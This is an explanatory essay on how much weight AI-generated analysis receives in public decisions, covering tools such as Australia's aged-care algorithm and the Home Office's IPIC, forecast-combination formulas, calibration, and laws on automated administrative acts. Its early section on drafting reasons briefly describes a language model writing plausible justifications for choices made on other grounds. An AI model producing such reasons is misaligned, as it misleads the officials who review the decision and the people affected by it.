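# How AI-generated analysis is given weight in public decisions and their review

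## What does it mean for AI analysis to have weight in a public decision?

AI analysis is any summary, score, classification, forecast, recommendation or draft that an artificial intelligence system produces and that a public body, such as a ministry, benefits agency, regulator or court, may use in reaching a decision. The deciding official is the person or office that the law empowers to make that decision. The weight of an AI analysis is how much it changes the decision from what it would have been without the analysis. For example, a score has great weight if it leads an official to grant an application they would otherwise have refused, but no weight if the official ignores it, however accurate it is.

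Governments use such systems widely, though more for internal processes than for making policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes an index of digital government. According to its paper *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, 70% of the countries in the 2023 index had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33% had used it to design and implement policy. The index leaves out the United States and Germany, among others. In Britain, the legal charity Public Law Project had recorded 55 tools by 2025 in its register of algorithmic tools used in administrative decision-making.

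### Where AI output enters a decision

To make a public decision, officials usually gather evidence, analyse it, choose an option and state their reasons. If someone challenges the decision, officials have to defend it on appeal or in judicial review, where a court examines whether it was lawful and adequately reasoned. AI output can enter at any of these stages.

At the first stage, AI mostly sorts material. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, used an AI tool to sort and analyse 22 million public comments on its net neutrality rules, which concern whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike (Coglianese and Lai, *Assessing Automated Administration*, 2022). A comment sorted into the wrong category may never reach the people making the decision. At the analysis stage, the output is more often an estimate of how risky a case is or what a policy will cost. South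 Korea's dBrain+ system, one of the OECD's examples, analyses economic, fiscal and financial data in real time to support risk assessment in public finance. At the decision stage, the output may be a recommendation to inspect, refuse or deport, or it may be the decision itself.

The stated reasons come next. They are part of the record, which is the set of documents and reasons that a decision rests on and that a court reviews it against. AI systems can already draft official documents and legal texts from templates and existing legislation. Drafting reasons raises a problem that drafting a memo does not, because stated reasons are supposed to be the ones the official actually acted on, and a language model can write a plausible justification for a choice made on other grounds. AI is also used at the last stage, in the courts, where Argentina's Prometea system speeds up case processing and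 people control how its output is used.

An early output can also be used for a different purpose later in the process. An AI-generated summary of a consultation starts as an aid to reading, but two stages later it may be in the file as evidence of what the public thinks, with no label showing that AI produced it.

### Direct entry and assessed entry

Direct entry means an AI output takes effect, or an official adopts it, without a person first assessing its quality. Assessed entry means the output counts only after a person or institution has examined it or the system that made it.

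Having a human somewhere in the process is not enough for assessed entry. In Australia's Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people who want to stay out of nursing homes, an assessor interviews the applicant and fills in a structured digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Two algorithms then set the applicant's level of funding and place in the queue. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* explains that the assessor's judgement shapes the facts that go in, but the rules do not let the assessor replace the result, even if it seems clinically wrong. Nobody has to examine the output before it takes effect, even though a professional has examined the applicant.

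Thorough testing of the algorithms beforehand could still have made this a case of assessed entry, but that seems not to have happened. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal administration, later found that the trials the government had cited covered early versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's reporting.

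How an AI output enters a decision is separate from how much weight it gets. An official may read an unchecked summary and give it almost no thought, and a legislature could order an agency to follow every result of a tool that an independent laboratory had tested for years.

### A scale of weight

Lawyers also separate weight from admissibility, which is whether the official may consider an input at all. An inadmissible output has no weight by rule, but a ruling that an output is admissible does not settle how much weight it deserves, which may be very little. The scale below begins with exclusion, for inadmissible outputs, and then sets out four degrees of weight for admissible ones.

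| Step | Effect of the output | What the deciding official does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | None | Decides without it |
| Background reading | Adds to the official's general picture of a problem | Rests the decision on other material |
| One input among several | Counts alongside other evidence | Weighs it, and remains free to decide the other way |
| Presumptive | Stands unless someone gives reasons to depart from it | Explains a departure, but not an acceptance |
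| Binding | Settles the point | Applies it |

A court, a statute or the public body itself can exclude AI analysis from a decision. In 2020 the UK Home Office dropped a "streaming tool" for visa applications. The tool used nationality and other factors to rate each application's risk as red, amber or green, according to EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants had challenged it as discriminatory and irrational. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the department stopped using it, pending a redesign, before the court could rule. The case therefore shows a public body removing an output from its process, but sets no precedent on whether such outputs are lawful.

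AI analysis can serve as background reading. For example, some governments use Polis, an open-source tool, to learn where citizens agree and disagree on a policy question. A minister who reads the resulting map of opinion may be better informed, but doesn't have to make any particular decision because of it.

The standard example of one input among several is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a criminal judge consult an algorithmic score at sentencing. According to Coglianese and Lai, the court upheld the practice because the score was not the "determinative factor" in the sentence. The court thus made admissibility depend on weight, since the judge could consider the score only if it did not decide the sentence.

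Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool for immigration enforcement, comes close to the presumptive step. It recommends what officials should do next in a case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool and found that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The materials refer to deportations and immigration bail conditions.

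The Australian care tool is binding, as the government removed assessors' power to override it from November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate inquiry what purpose the assessors then served. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that Support at Home has eight funding levels, from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and that an error of one level can cost or gain a person thousands of dollars.

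The result binds the assessor, but not everyone who may look at the case later. About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment when the Hindustan Times article appeared. Figures in Aged Care Guide, which appear to cover such requests, show 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside, with 215 requests withdrawn and 102 lacking legal standing. These figures suggest that reviewers changed more than half of the results they ruled on, but they can't be used to estimate the tool's error rate because people who appeal are not a random sample.

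The Ombudsman has since recommended that the law let assessors override the algorithm, and a Senate committee has called for the same change, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government's nearer-term response is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

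Some readers would not call either of these last two tools AI. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the care tool as a "rules-based algorithm", and the Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained". *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into five classes: those with hand-written rules, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It notes that widely cited papers have called all five "AI". The type of system strongly affects whether anyone can inspect its logic, but it matters less for weight, since a hand-written rule can bind an official as tightly as a neural network can.

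### Formal and actual weight

Formal weight is the weight that a law, policy or label assigns to an output. Actual weight is the difference the output makes in practice. The two can differ, and IPIC is an ongoing dispute about whether they do.

According to a decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Home Office says that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for either. The tool's output is therefore formally advisory, but only officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation. In a statement that Privacy International published with its complaint to the ICO, lawyers for people in immigration detention say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. The tool also influences officials before they accept or reject anything, because it returns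 cases in order of priority and so affects which people they look at first.

Neither this evidence nor an acceptance rate would establish how much weight IPIC actually has. Suppose officials accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations. The tool changed ten decisions if officials would have taken the same action without it in 940 of those 950 cases, but 450 if they would have done so in only 500. In the second situation, "advisory" would be a poor description of the tool. Telling the two situations apart requires a comparison, such as with similar cases that officials decide without seeing the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is one reason to expect actual weight to exceed formal weight.

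AI analysis can also, in principle, have less weight in practice than it has formally. An Australian assessor cannot change the algorithm's result but enters the answers used to compute it, which leaves some room for judgement (or strategic form-filling) under a formally binding rule.

The test in *Loomis* looks less secure because a judge can sincerely say that a score was not determinative even when it changed the sentence. The test depends on the judge's own account of what influenced the decision, which neither the defendant nor a higher court can easily check.

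### What a review can examine

Someone who checks an AI-assisted decision may examine the single output, the system that produced it, or the decision that used it. A finding about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Socialmag describes a family whose mother has a progressive neurological illness and who were given a waiting time of ten to eleven months. Re-examining her file might show that this output was wrong, but not how often the tool makes such mistakes. That requires testing the system on many cases. The Hindustan Times article describes the best way to do this, which is to carry out many assessments, find out what care people turned out to need, and check whether the services they received led to good results. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. The designers relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers implied.

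Reviewing the decision is different again, because the reviewer asks whether the official had the power to act, considered the right things and gave adequate reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines whether two Australian agencies acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support. The Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, calls the cancellations unlawful and criticises how the department went about correcting them. Software that does exactly what its programmers intended can still produce unlawful decisions if what they intended departs from the statute.

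In April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the aged care tool but not the tool itself, a limit that critics ridiculed, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the October 2026 report, the Ombudsman went further and found the system's administration unreasonable. The Ombudsman's criticism is strong on law, oversight and explanation, but the investigation did not measure whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound, and the report recommended an independent evaluation of that.

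### Why public bodies face special demands

According to the OECD, governments have a duty of care for the public good that goes beyond that of companies. A shop that uses AI to set its prices has to explain its method to customers only as far as consumer and data protection law require. Customers who dislike the prices can go elsewhere, but an applicant for home care or a person on immigration bail has no other state to apply to. In practice, the government's duty consists of four demands.

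A public body needs legal authority for what it does, and a statute that gives a decision to an official may not allow the official to hand it to a machine. In England and Wales, the question of when a statute allows this is unsettled. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* lists the lawfulness of using an automated system to discharge a particular statutory function among the questions that "remain unanswered", and the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on public sector automated decision-making. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic legal barrier in the United States, so long as agencies act with care. They argue in part that a machine-learning system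 works only if someone has stated its goal with mathematical precision, which gives it a clearer governing principle than many statutes give to officials.

That kind of precision does not satisfy the demand for reasons, because the people governed by a rule may still not know what it is. The Ombudsman found no meaningful public explanation of how the care algorithm turns answers into a result. The Australian health department published some of the calculation rules on 6 October 2026, but it is still unclear whether they allow proper independent scrutiny.

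Applying the same rule to everyone can reduce the inconsistency of human decisions. Coglianese and Lai point to US disability benefits, where outcomes differ markedly from one administrator to another, and the Australian government removed the override to make decisions more consistent. But a rule applied consistently can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits rule that rejects anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave even though it doesn't mention sex.

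The right to challenge a decision is of little use to a person who does not know that an algorithm played a part in it. The lawyers who complained about IPIC had seen no evidence that the Home Office tells people when it uses the tool on their data. Even people who find out and reach a court may get limited help, because judicial review is "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to SCL's account of the Law Commission's project.

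## How much weight does a piece of AI analysis deserve?

An AI output can have more or less weight in practice than it deserves. When the output estimates a fact, such as how many hours of care a person will need, a standard way to work out the right weight is to treat the official's estimate and the AI's as two imperfect measurements of the same quantity and find the mix that comes closest to the truth on average. Bates and Granger proposed this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work on the problem.

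### Combining two estimates

Suppose that an official and an AI system each estimate how many hours of home care applicants will need in a month. The official's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 10 hours, and the AI's have one of 5 hours. The numbers are fictional. Neither source is biased, which means that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many applicants. If $H$ is the official's estimate and $A$ is the AI's, the combined estimate is

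$$C = H + w(A - H) = wA + (1-w)H$$

where $w$ is the weight on the AI. A weight of 0 leaves the official's estimate as it was, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the AI's.

Assume for now that the errors are independent, so that an official's overestimate for one applicant gives no clue about whether the AI has overestimated too. The variance of the combined error (its standard deviation squared) is then

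$$V = w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_H^2$$

This is a U-shaped curve in $w$. Its lowest point is where its slope, $2w\sigma_A^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_H^2$, equals zero, which happens at

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2} = \frac{100}{25 + 100} = 0.8$$

The best weight on the AI's estimate is therefore the official's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With variances of 25 for the AI and 100 for the official, that weight is 0.8, and the combined estimate has a variance of $0.8^2 \times 25 + 0.2^2 \times 100 = 20$. This is lower than the AI's variance alone, so the official's estimate improves the result even though its typical error is twice as large.

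Independence is a generous assumption, because an official and an AI system often work from the same file. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance gains a term, $2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_A\sigma_H$. Setting the slope to zero again gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2 - \rho\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_H}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, $\rho\sigma_A\sigma_H$ is 25, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is $(100-25)/(125-50) = 1$. The variance is then 25, the same as for the AI alone. A reviewer who shares this much of the AI's error and is half as precise doesn't make the estimate more accurate, though the law may still require the reviewer for other reasons.

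Above that point, the best weight on the AI exceeds 1. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 5/10. When the correlation is above that ratio, an official's estimate that is higher than the AI's is a sign that both are too high, so the best estimate is lower than the AI's. It would be hard to explain to an applicant that they received less care because the official gave a higher estimate of their needs.

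The limit of 0.5 is specific to this example. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that if the official and the AI were equally precise, the best weight would be one half at any correlation below 1. The benefit of combining them would still shrink as the correlation rose. Yes-or-no judgements have a similar limit. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that two judges who are each right 80% of the time can gain from combining their answers only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, and that the limit gets stricter as the judges get more accurate.

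*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, quite strongly on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and more modestly on a set of social science studies. The researchers tried to make the models err differently, for instance by telling them to argue against the human view or to use other information, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompting strategy and task. This suggests that a reviewer adds most by knowing something the AI does not, such as what the applicant's home looks like, and may add little by rereading the file the AI has already processed.

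Bias changes the answer in the other direction. Go back to independent errors, but suppose that the AI's estimates are off by 10 hours on average and the public body doesn't know whether they are too high or too low. What matters now is the average squared error, which for the AI is its variance plus the square of its bias, or $25 + 100 = 125$. Because the official is unbiased and the errors are independent, the same derivation goes through with 125 in place of 25:

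$$w^* = \frac{100}{125 + 100} = \frac{100}{225} \approx 0.44$$

If the body knew that the estimates were 10 hours too high, it could subtract 10 from each and go back to a weight of 0.8. The lecture notes make this kind of correction by fitting a regression with a constant term to past forecasts and outcomes.

The last column of this table shows the accuracy lost by using a weight of 0.8 when the assumptions behind it are false. The official working alone has an average squared error of 100 throughout.

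| Situation | Best weight on the AI | Average squared error at the best weight | Average squared error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no bias | 0.80 | 20 | 20 |
| Error correlation of 0.5, no bias | 1.00 | 25 | 28 |
| Independent errors, AI bias of 10 | 0.44 | 56 | 84 |

In the middle row, an official who treats the AI as an independent second opinion ends up with a worse estimate than the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this mistake, which it calls "correlation neglect". It also shows that access to AI cannot make a perfectly rational decision-maker less accurate, so any loss of accuracy comes from how people use the output.

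A real public body would have to estimate the weight from past cases, and its estimate would be uncertain. Claeskens and colleagues show that this uncertainty adds to the error of the combination, which is why a simple average so often beats "optimal" weights in practice. In the first example, an equal split gives a variance of 31.25, compared with 20 for the best weights. By their formula, the body would do better to split equally only if its estimate of the weight were typically out by more than about 0.3. If the standard deviations were 10 and 8, an error of about 0.11 would be enough. A body would therefore gain little from precise weights when the official and the AI are about equally good. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) adds that the conditions that determine the best weights change over time. A supplier's update to its model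 could change them overnight.

### Measuring the weight an official gives

Psychologists use the same fraction, $w$, to measure how much weight a person actually gave to a piece of advice. They call it the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose an official expects a road repair to cost 100 million euros, sees an AI estimate of 140 million, and settles on 130 million. The weight of advice is $30/40 = 0.75$. This would be about right if the AI's errors were independent of the official's and half as large, but much too high for the biased AI above. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people in experiments usually move less than this.

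Researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 on advice, which means averaging it with one's own estimate, as the benchmark for using advice well. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), averaging is the most accurate policy if the adviser is drawn at random from the same population as the person being advised. An AI system is not from that population, so the right weight for its advice depends on the error rates of both the system and the person.

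The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* follows the usual practice of treating those cases as missing data. But agreement may affect what an official does, for instance by making them confident enough to skip a home visit. The measure also requires an initial estimate, which officials may never form if the AI's answer is already on the screen when they open a case. Asking them to record their own view before seeing the answer, at least in a sample of cases, would supply one.

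### What a public body has to know

The body needs error rates for both the AI and its own officials, on cases like the ones it will decide. An error rate from elsewhere may not apply. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic forecasting system that works well in stable times and then fails in a recession caused by a pandemic. They suggest running a new system alongside officials for a period. If the body later learns the right answers, this would also show how often the AI and the officials make errors on the same cases, which separate tests can't show.

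Learning the right answers is often the hardest part of testing an AI system. If a government refuses someone a visa, nobody finds out whether that person would have overstayed. Officials' past decisions are a poor substitute, because measuring the AI against them assumes that the officials were always right, so the test can never show that the AI is better than they are. Where the officials were biased, the test would reward an AI system for copying their bias.

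Many systems also attach a probability or confidence score to each output, and the body needs to know if these scores are calibrated. A system is calibrated if things it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other scores. Officials can use calibrated scores to give some outputs more weight than others, whereas if they know only the average error rate, they have to give every output the same weight. But calibration isn't enough on its own. If 10% of applicants are ineligible, a system that gives every applicant a 10% chance of being ineligible is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help officials tell which applicants are more likely to be ineligible.

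The score attached to an AI output may look like a probability without being one. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. She applied a rule that would send any output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, even though about 31% of the labels disagreed with those of human coders. With other set-ups, it flagged as many as 41%. The result shows that a plausible review rule can miss nearly all of a system's disagreements with human coders. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the score may have come from a point in the text before the final answer.

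Lastly, the body has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit is nine times as bad as wrongly paying it, and that $p$ is the calibrated probability that an applicant is ineligible. Refusing has an expected loss of $9(1-p)$ and paying has an expected loss of $p$, so the official should refuse only if $p$ is above 0.9. An AI score of 0.8 is fairly strong evidence of ineligibility, but the official should still pay. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights also depend strongly on how much worse it is to err in one direction than in the other.

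### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An overall accuracy figure leaves out most of this information. If 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a system that clears every claim is 98% accurate and catches no fraud.

Yorke's experiment also shows that set-ups with nearly the same average accuracy can label individual cases differently. The eight set-ups agreed with the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of the questions, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. If the labels had decided people's benefits, the choice of set-up would have changed the result for about one person in four.

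Performance also varied widely by topic. Of the 480 labels that the set-ups gave to questions about public lands, 440 disagreed with the human coding. A ministry that used the labels to measure Parliament's attention to the subject would have found far less than the human coders did. Accuracy can also vary between groups of people. A care algorithm that is accurate for most applicants might do badly for those with a rare degenerative illness, but its average accuracy would barely fall because there are so few of them.

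Supporters of a system can also raise its measured accuracy without improving the system. When Yorke dropped every question on which the set-ups disagreed, the accuracy of her default set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, but no labels had changed and half of the public lands questions were gone. Agreement between set-ups does not prove much either, since all eight agreed on a label for 191 questions to which the human coders had given a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, as many questions cover more than one topic.

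The study covers one task and one older model, so its percentages are a poor guide to what a public body would find today. The argument about averages doesn't depend on those percentages, because a better system's remaining errors can also be concentrated in one group.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The figure of nine in the benefits example is a judgment of how bad one mistake is compared with another. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about it, so no test of an AI system could have supplied it.

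The weighting formulas don't apply to this kind of disagreement because they assume there is a true value. They define an error as the distance between an estimate and that value, and they work because errors in different directions partly cancel out. Suppose an official thinks a regulator should require firms to spend up to 5 million euros to prevent a death, and an AI system produces a figure of 12 million. The average, 8.5 million, is a compromise, but it isn't more accurate than either figure because there is no true value to compare them with.

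Public decisions mix the two kinds of question in different proportions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) puts benefits and licensing decisions at one end, since they mostly match facts to criteria already set by law. Air quality standards and drug approvals combine scientific evidence with judgements about how much cost is worth how much safety. Choices such as how to balance privacy against security are at the other end, and remain contested even when the experts agree on the science. Caputo expects AI to help most with benefits and licensing decisions, and sees the most serious risks in these contested choices.

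He warns there of "values laundering", which means presenting a contested choice as a technical result. For example, a council that has to close one of three libraries might ask an AI system to score them for efficiency. The ranking depends on how the score weighs visitor numbers against the distance to the next library. If the council cites the analysis as its reason for closing the library in the poorest district, it has made a choice about whose access matters most without any councillor having to defend it.

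How easily this happens depends on the type of system. A purpose-built machine-learning model needs a precisely stated goal, so someone has to put a number on trade-offs such as how much accuracy to give up for more proportionate outcomes between groups. Coglianese and Lai say that agencies need enough statutory direction and input from society to do this. The number can be published and debated, although a contractor may also set it without telling anyone. A public body can use a general-purpose language model without anyone there choosing a number, but when an official asks the model which of two policies is better, the answer already contains a trade-off. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that such models have values that come from their training and corporate design decisions, and that users who treat the output as neutral information may adopt these values without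 noticing.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) goes further and argues that even accuracy, which seems like a technical goal, is not politically neutral. The benefits example supports a modest version of this claim. A body that picks the system with the highest overall accuracy treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad, whether or not it means to.

### Comparison with actual officials

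Coglianese and Lai think an AI tool should be judged by whether it does a given task better than people do. They reject the comparison, sometimes made by critics of AI in government, with an ideal official who is careful, consistent and open about their reasons. They list many human failings. Officials get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and give too much importance to recent or memorable events. Judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. Working in groups doesn't reliably help, because groups tend to exaggerate biases their members share.

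They also cite studies suggesting that AI could bring large gains. One estimated that using algorithms in bail decisions could reduce jailing rates by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another estimated that algorithms could help environmental inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are upper estimates, and the actual results would depend on how judges and inspectors used the output.

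For questions of fact, the AI should be compared with actual officials, as the weighting formula already does. The best weight depends on the AI's errors relative to the official's, so a mediocre system deserves a lot of weight if the officials are worse. But the better of the two shouldn't necessarily decide alone. The AI in the first example was twice as precise as the official and still deserved a weight of only 0.8. If the official had been twice as precise as the AI, the AI would have deserved 0.2.

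Average error rates also don't show how errors are spread across people. Officials make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one official misjudges may do better with the next. Someone whom a national system misjudges is likely to get the same answer each time they apply. But Coglianese and Lai note that fixing one algorithm may be easier than retraining many people. Which of these matters more depends on whether anyone is looking for the system's errors and has the power to correct them.

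The comparison with people is a weaker argument for AI on questions of value. People hide value choices too, and Caputo acknowledges that scientific advice to governments has also been accused of presenting such choices as neutral. But this is a reason to make officials and their advisers disclose their value choices, and it gives no authority to those inside an AI system. When a statute leaves a trade-off to a minister, the minister may make it badly, but Parliament and voters can hold the minister responsible.

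Caputo proposes that AI set out the trade-offs and who would gain and lose from each option, and that democratic institutions make the choice. The system would still have some influence, because the options it leaves out are less likely to be chosen. Under this arrangement, an AI forecast of how many deaths a stricter air quality standard would prevent could deserve a weight of 0.8 if the system had a good record on similar forecasts. Its judgment that the standard is worth the cost would have no comparable record, and would deserve only as much weight as the reasons given for it, which officials can judge directly.

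## When do AI outputs shape decisions without being assessed first?

Working out how much weight an AI output deserves is useful only if someone applies that weight. In direct entry, nobody does. This can happen when a law authorises fully automated decisions, when officials routinely follow a score or draft meant to be advisory, or when a summary replaces the documents an official would otherwise have read.

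### Laws that authorise automation

Since 2017, Germany has let authorities fully automate some administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as a fee notice or a permit. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows this only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) lets the authority choose between several outcomes. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) lets it judge whether a case meets a vague condition, such as whether a candidate is suitable for the civil service.

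Section 35a therefore doesn't authorise any particular use by itself. Public broadcasters, for example, have a separate permission to automate notices about the broadcasting fee, which excludes discretionary decisions just as Section 35a does (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*). Tax and social security law use a different test, under which authorities may automate a decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it individually (Guckelberger, 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*).

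The exclusion in section 35a prevents computers from making most value choices. If a statute sets a fee and lists the exemptions, the legislature has already made the trade-offs, and the system only applies them to the facts. Most German states copied the federal rule, but there is pressure to change it. According to the industry association Bitkom, the federal government's modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. In a progress report, the government also planned to put a bill amending the Act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

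Bavaria went further in December 2026, when its parliament voted to let AI take discretionary decisions. The state government's bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), added a sentence permitting fully automated administrative acts, with no exception for discretionary decisions. The first uses are likely to be modest. Florian Herrmann, the minister heading the state chancellery, named grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits, according to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung. The Greens called the law a "blank cheque" because it sets no limits on where AI may decide, and the Social Democrats predicted a large number of lawsuits that would shift bureaucratic work to the courts.

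Herrmann mainly argues that officials who exercise discretion are often just estimating probabilities, such as the chance that someone will reoffend or that a child is in danger. БНТ Новини's *Алгоритми вместо социални работници*, a Bulgarian version of a report by the Bavarian broadcaster BR, presents this argument and a reply from Mario Martini, a law professor in Munich. Martini says that the law also requires officials to balance conflicting interests, and that an algorithm that finds patterns in past cases cannot do this.

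Herrmann is right about one part of the task, which is estimating risk. A good model might estimate the probability that a child will come to harm better than a social worker. But whether a 20% risk is high enough to take the child away from its parents is a value judgement. The same report describes a child protection worker in Freising who thought that a child should leave its family. His colleague, who had made the same home visit, gave more importance to the bond between the child and its parents. Their manager agreed with the colleague, and the worker now thinks they were right. A single case proves little, but here the colleague contributed a different view of what mattered, which a more precise risk score would not have provided.

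Austria has also moved to allow fully automated decisions. According to the explanatory notes published by Parlament Österreich, its procedural law used to require a human to approve each decision. The upper house approved an amendment on 8 October 2026, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The tabloid Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, citing the technology site heise, reports that the amendment also covers cases involving discretion. The government presents it as a law for mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), ministers must name the permitted areas by regulation, and the authority must test the system, monitor whether its decisions are lawful and be able to intervene at any time.

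If authorities do these tests and checks well, AI outputs could be assessed before they shape decisions. The other main protection is the right to object afterwards. Automated decisions must be labelled, and anyone who receives such a decision can object within two weeks. If they do, the decision lapses and a human makes a new one. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports the opposition's complaint that the authority, rather than parliament, decides where to use automation. It also reports that an authority can cancel a decision within two months if it suspects an error.

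People can object without giving reasons, but this safeguard relies on them noticing a mistake. A homeowner can probably tell that a sewer charge is twice last year's, but an applicant whose grant depends on a calculation they have never seen may not notice an error until the two weeks for objecting are over.

### Scores and drafts that people adopt

An output can also decide a case without any law giving it that role. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses some of these situations. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.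 Public bodies that automate under a national statute usually need the last exception.

The word "solely" seems to let a body avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, C-634/21), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to a person identified only as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it made no decisions, since the banks decided whom to lend to.

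The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. The most important finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On SCHUFA's reading, OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and the agency that did know had no duty to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

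The case was about private lending, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies. If a tax office scores people for fraud risk and a benefits agency nearly always stops payments to those with high scores, the tax office may be making the decision in the legal sense, even if it calls the score advisory.

The judgment thus goes by a score's actual weight in a decision rather than its formal weight. A bank's refusal rate is imperfect evidence of actual weight, because the bank might have refused many of the same people without the score. An acceptance rate for the Home Office's IPIC tool has the same limitation. But an outsider can check a refusal rate more easily than a judge's statement that a score was not determinative, as in *Loomis*. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Court of Justice left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's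 case. It also left open whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it.

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it doesn't normally apply to a draft of a general rule. In January 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's language model Gemini write such drafts, citing department records and interviews with six staff members. The department regulates the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, among other things.

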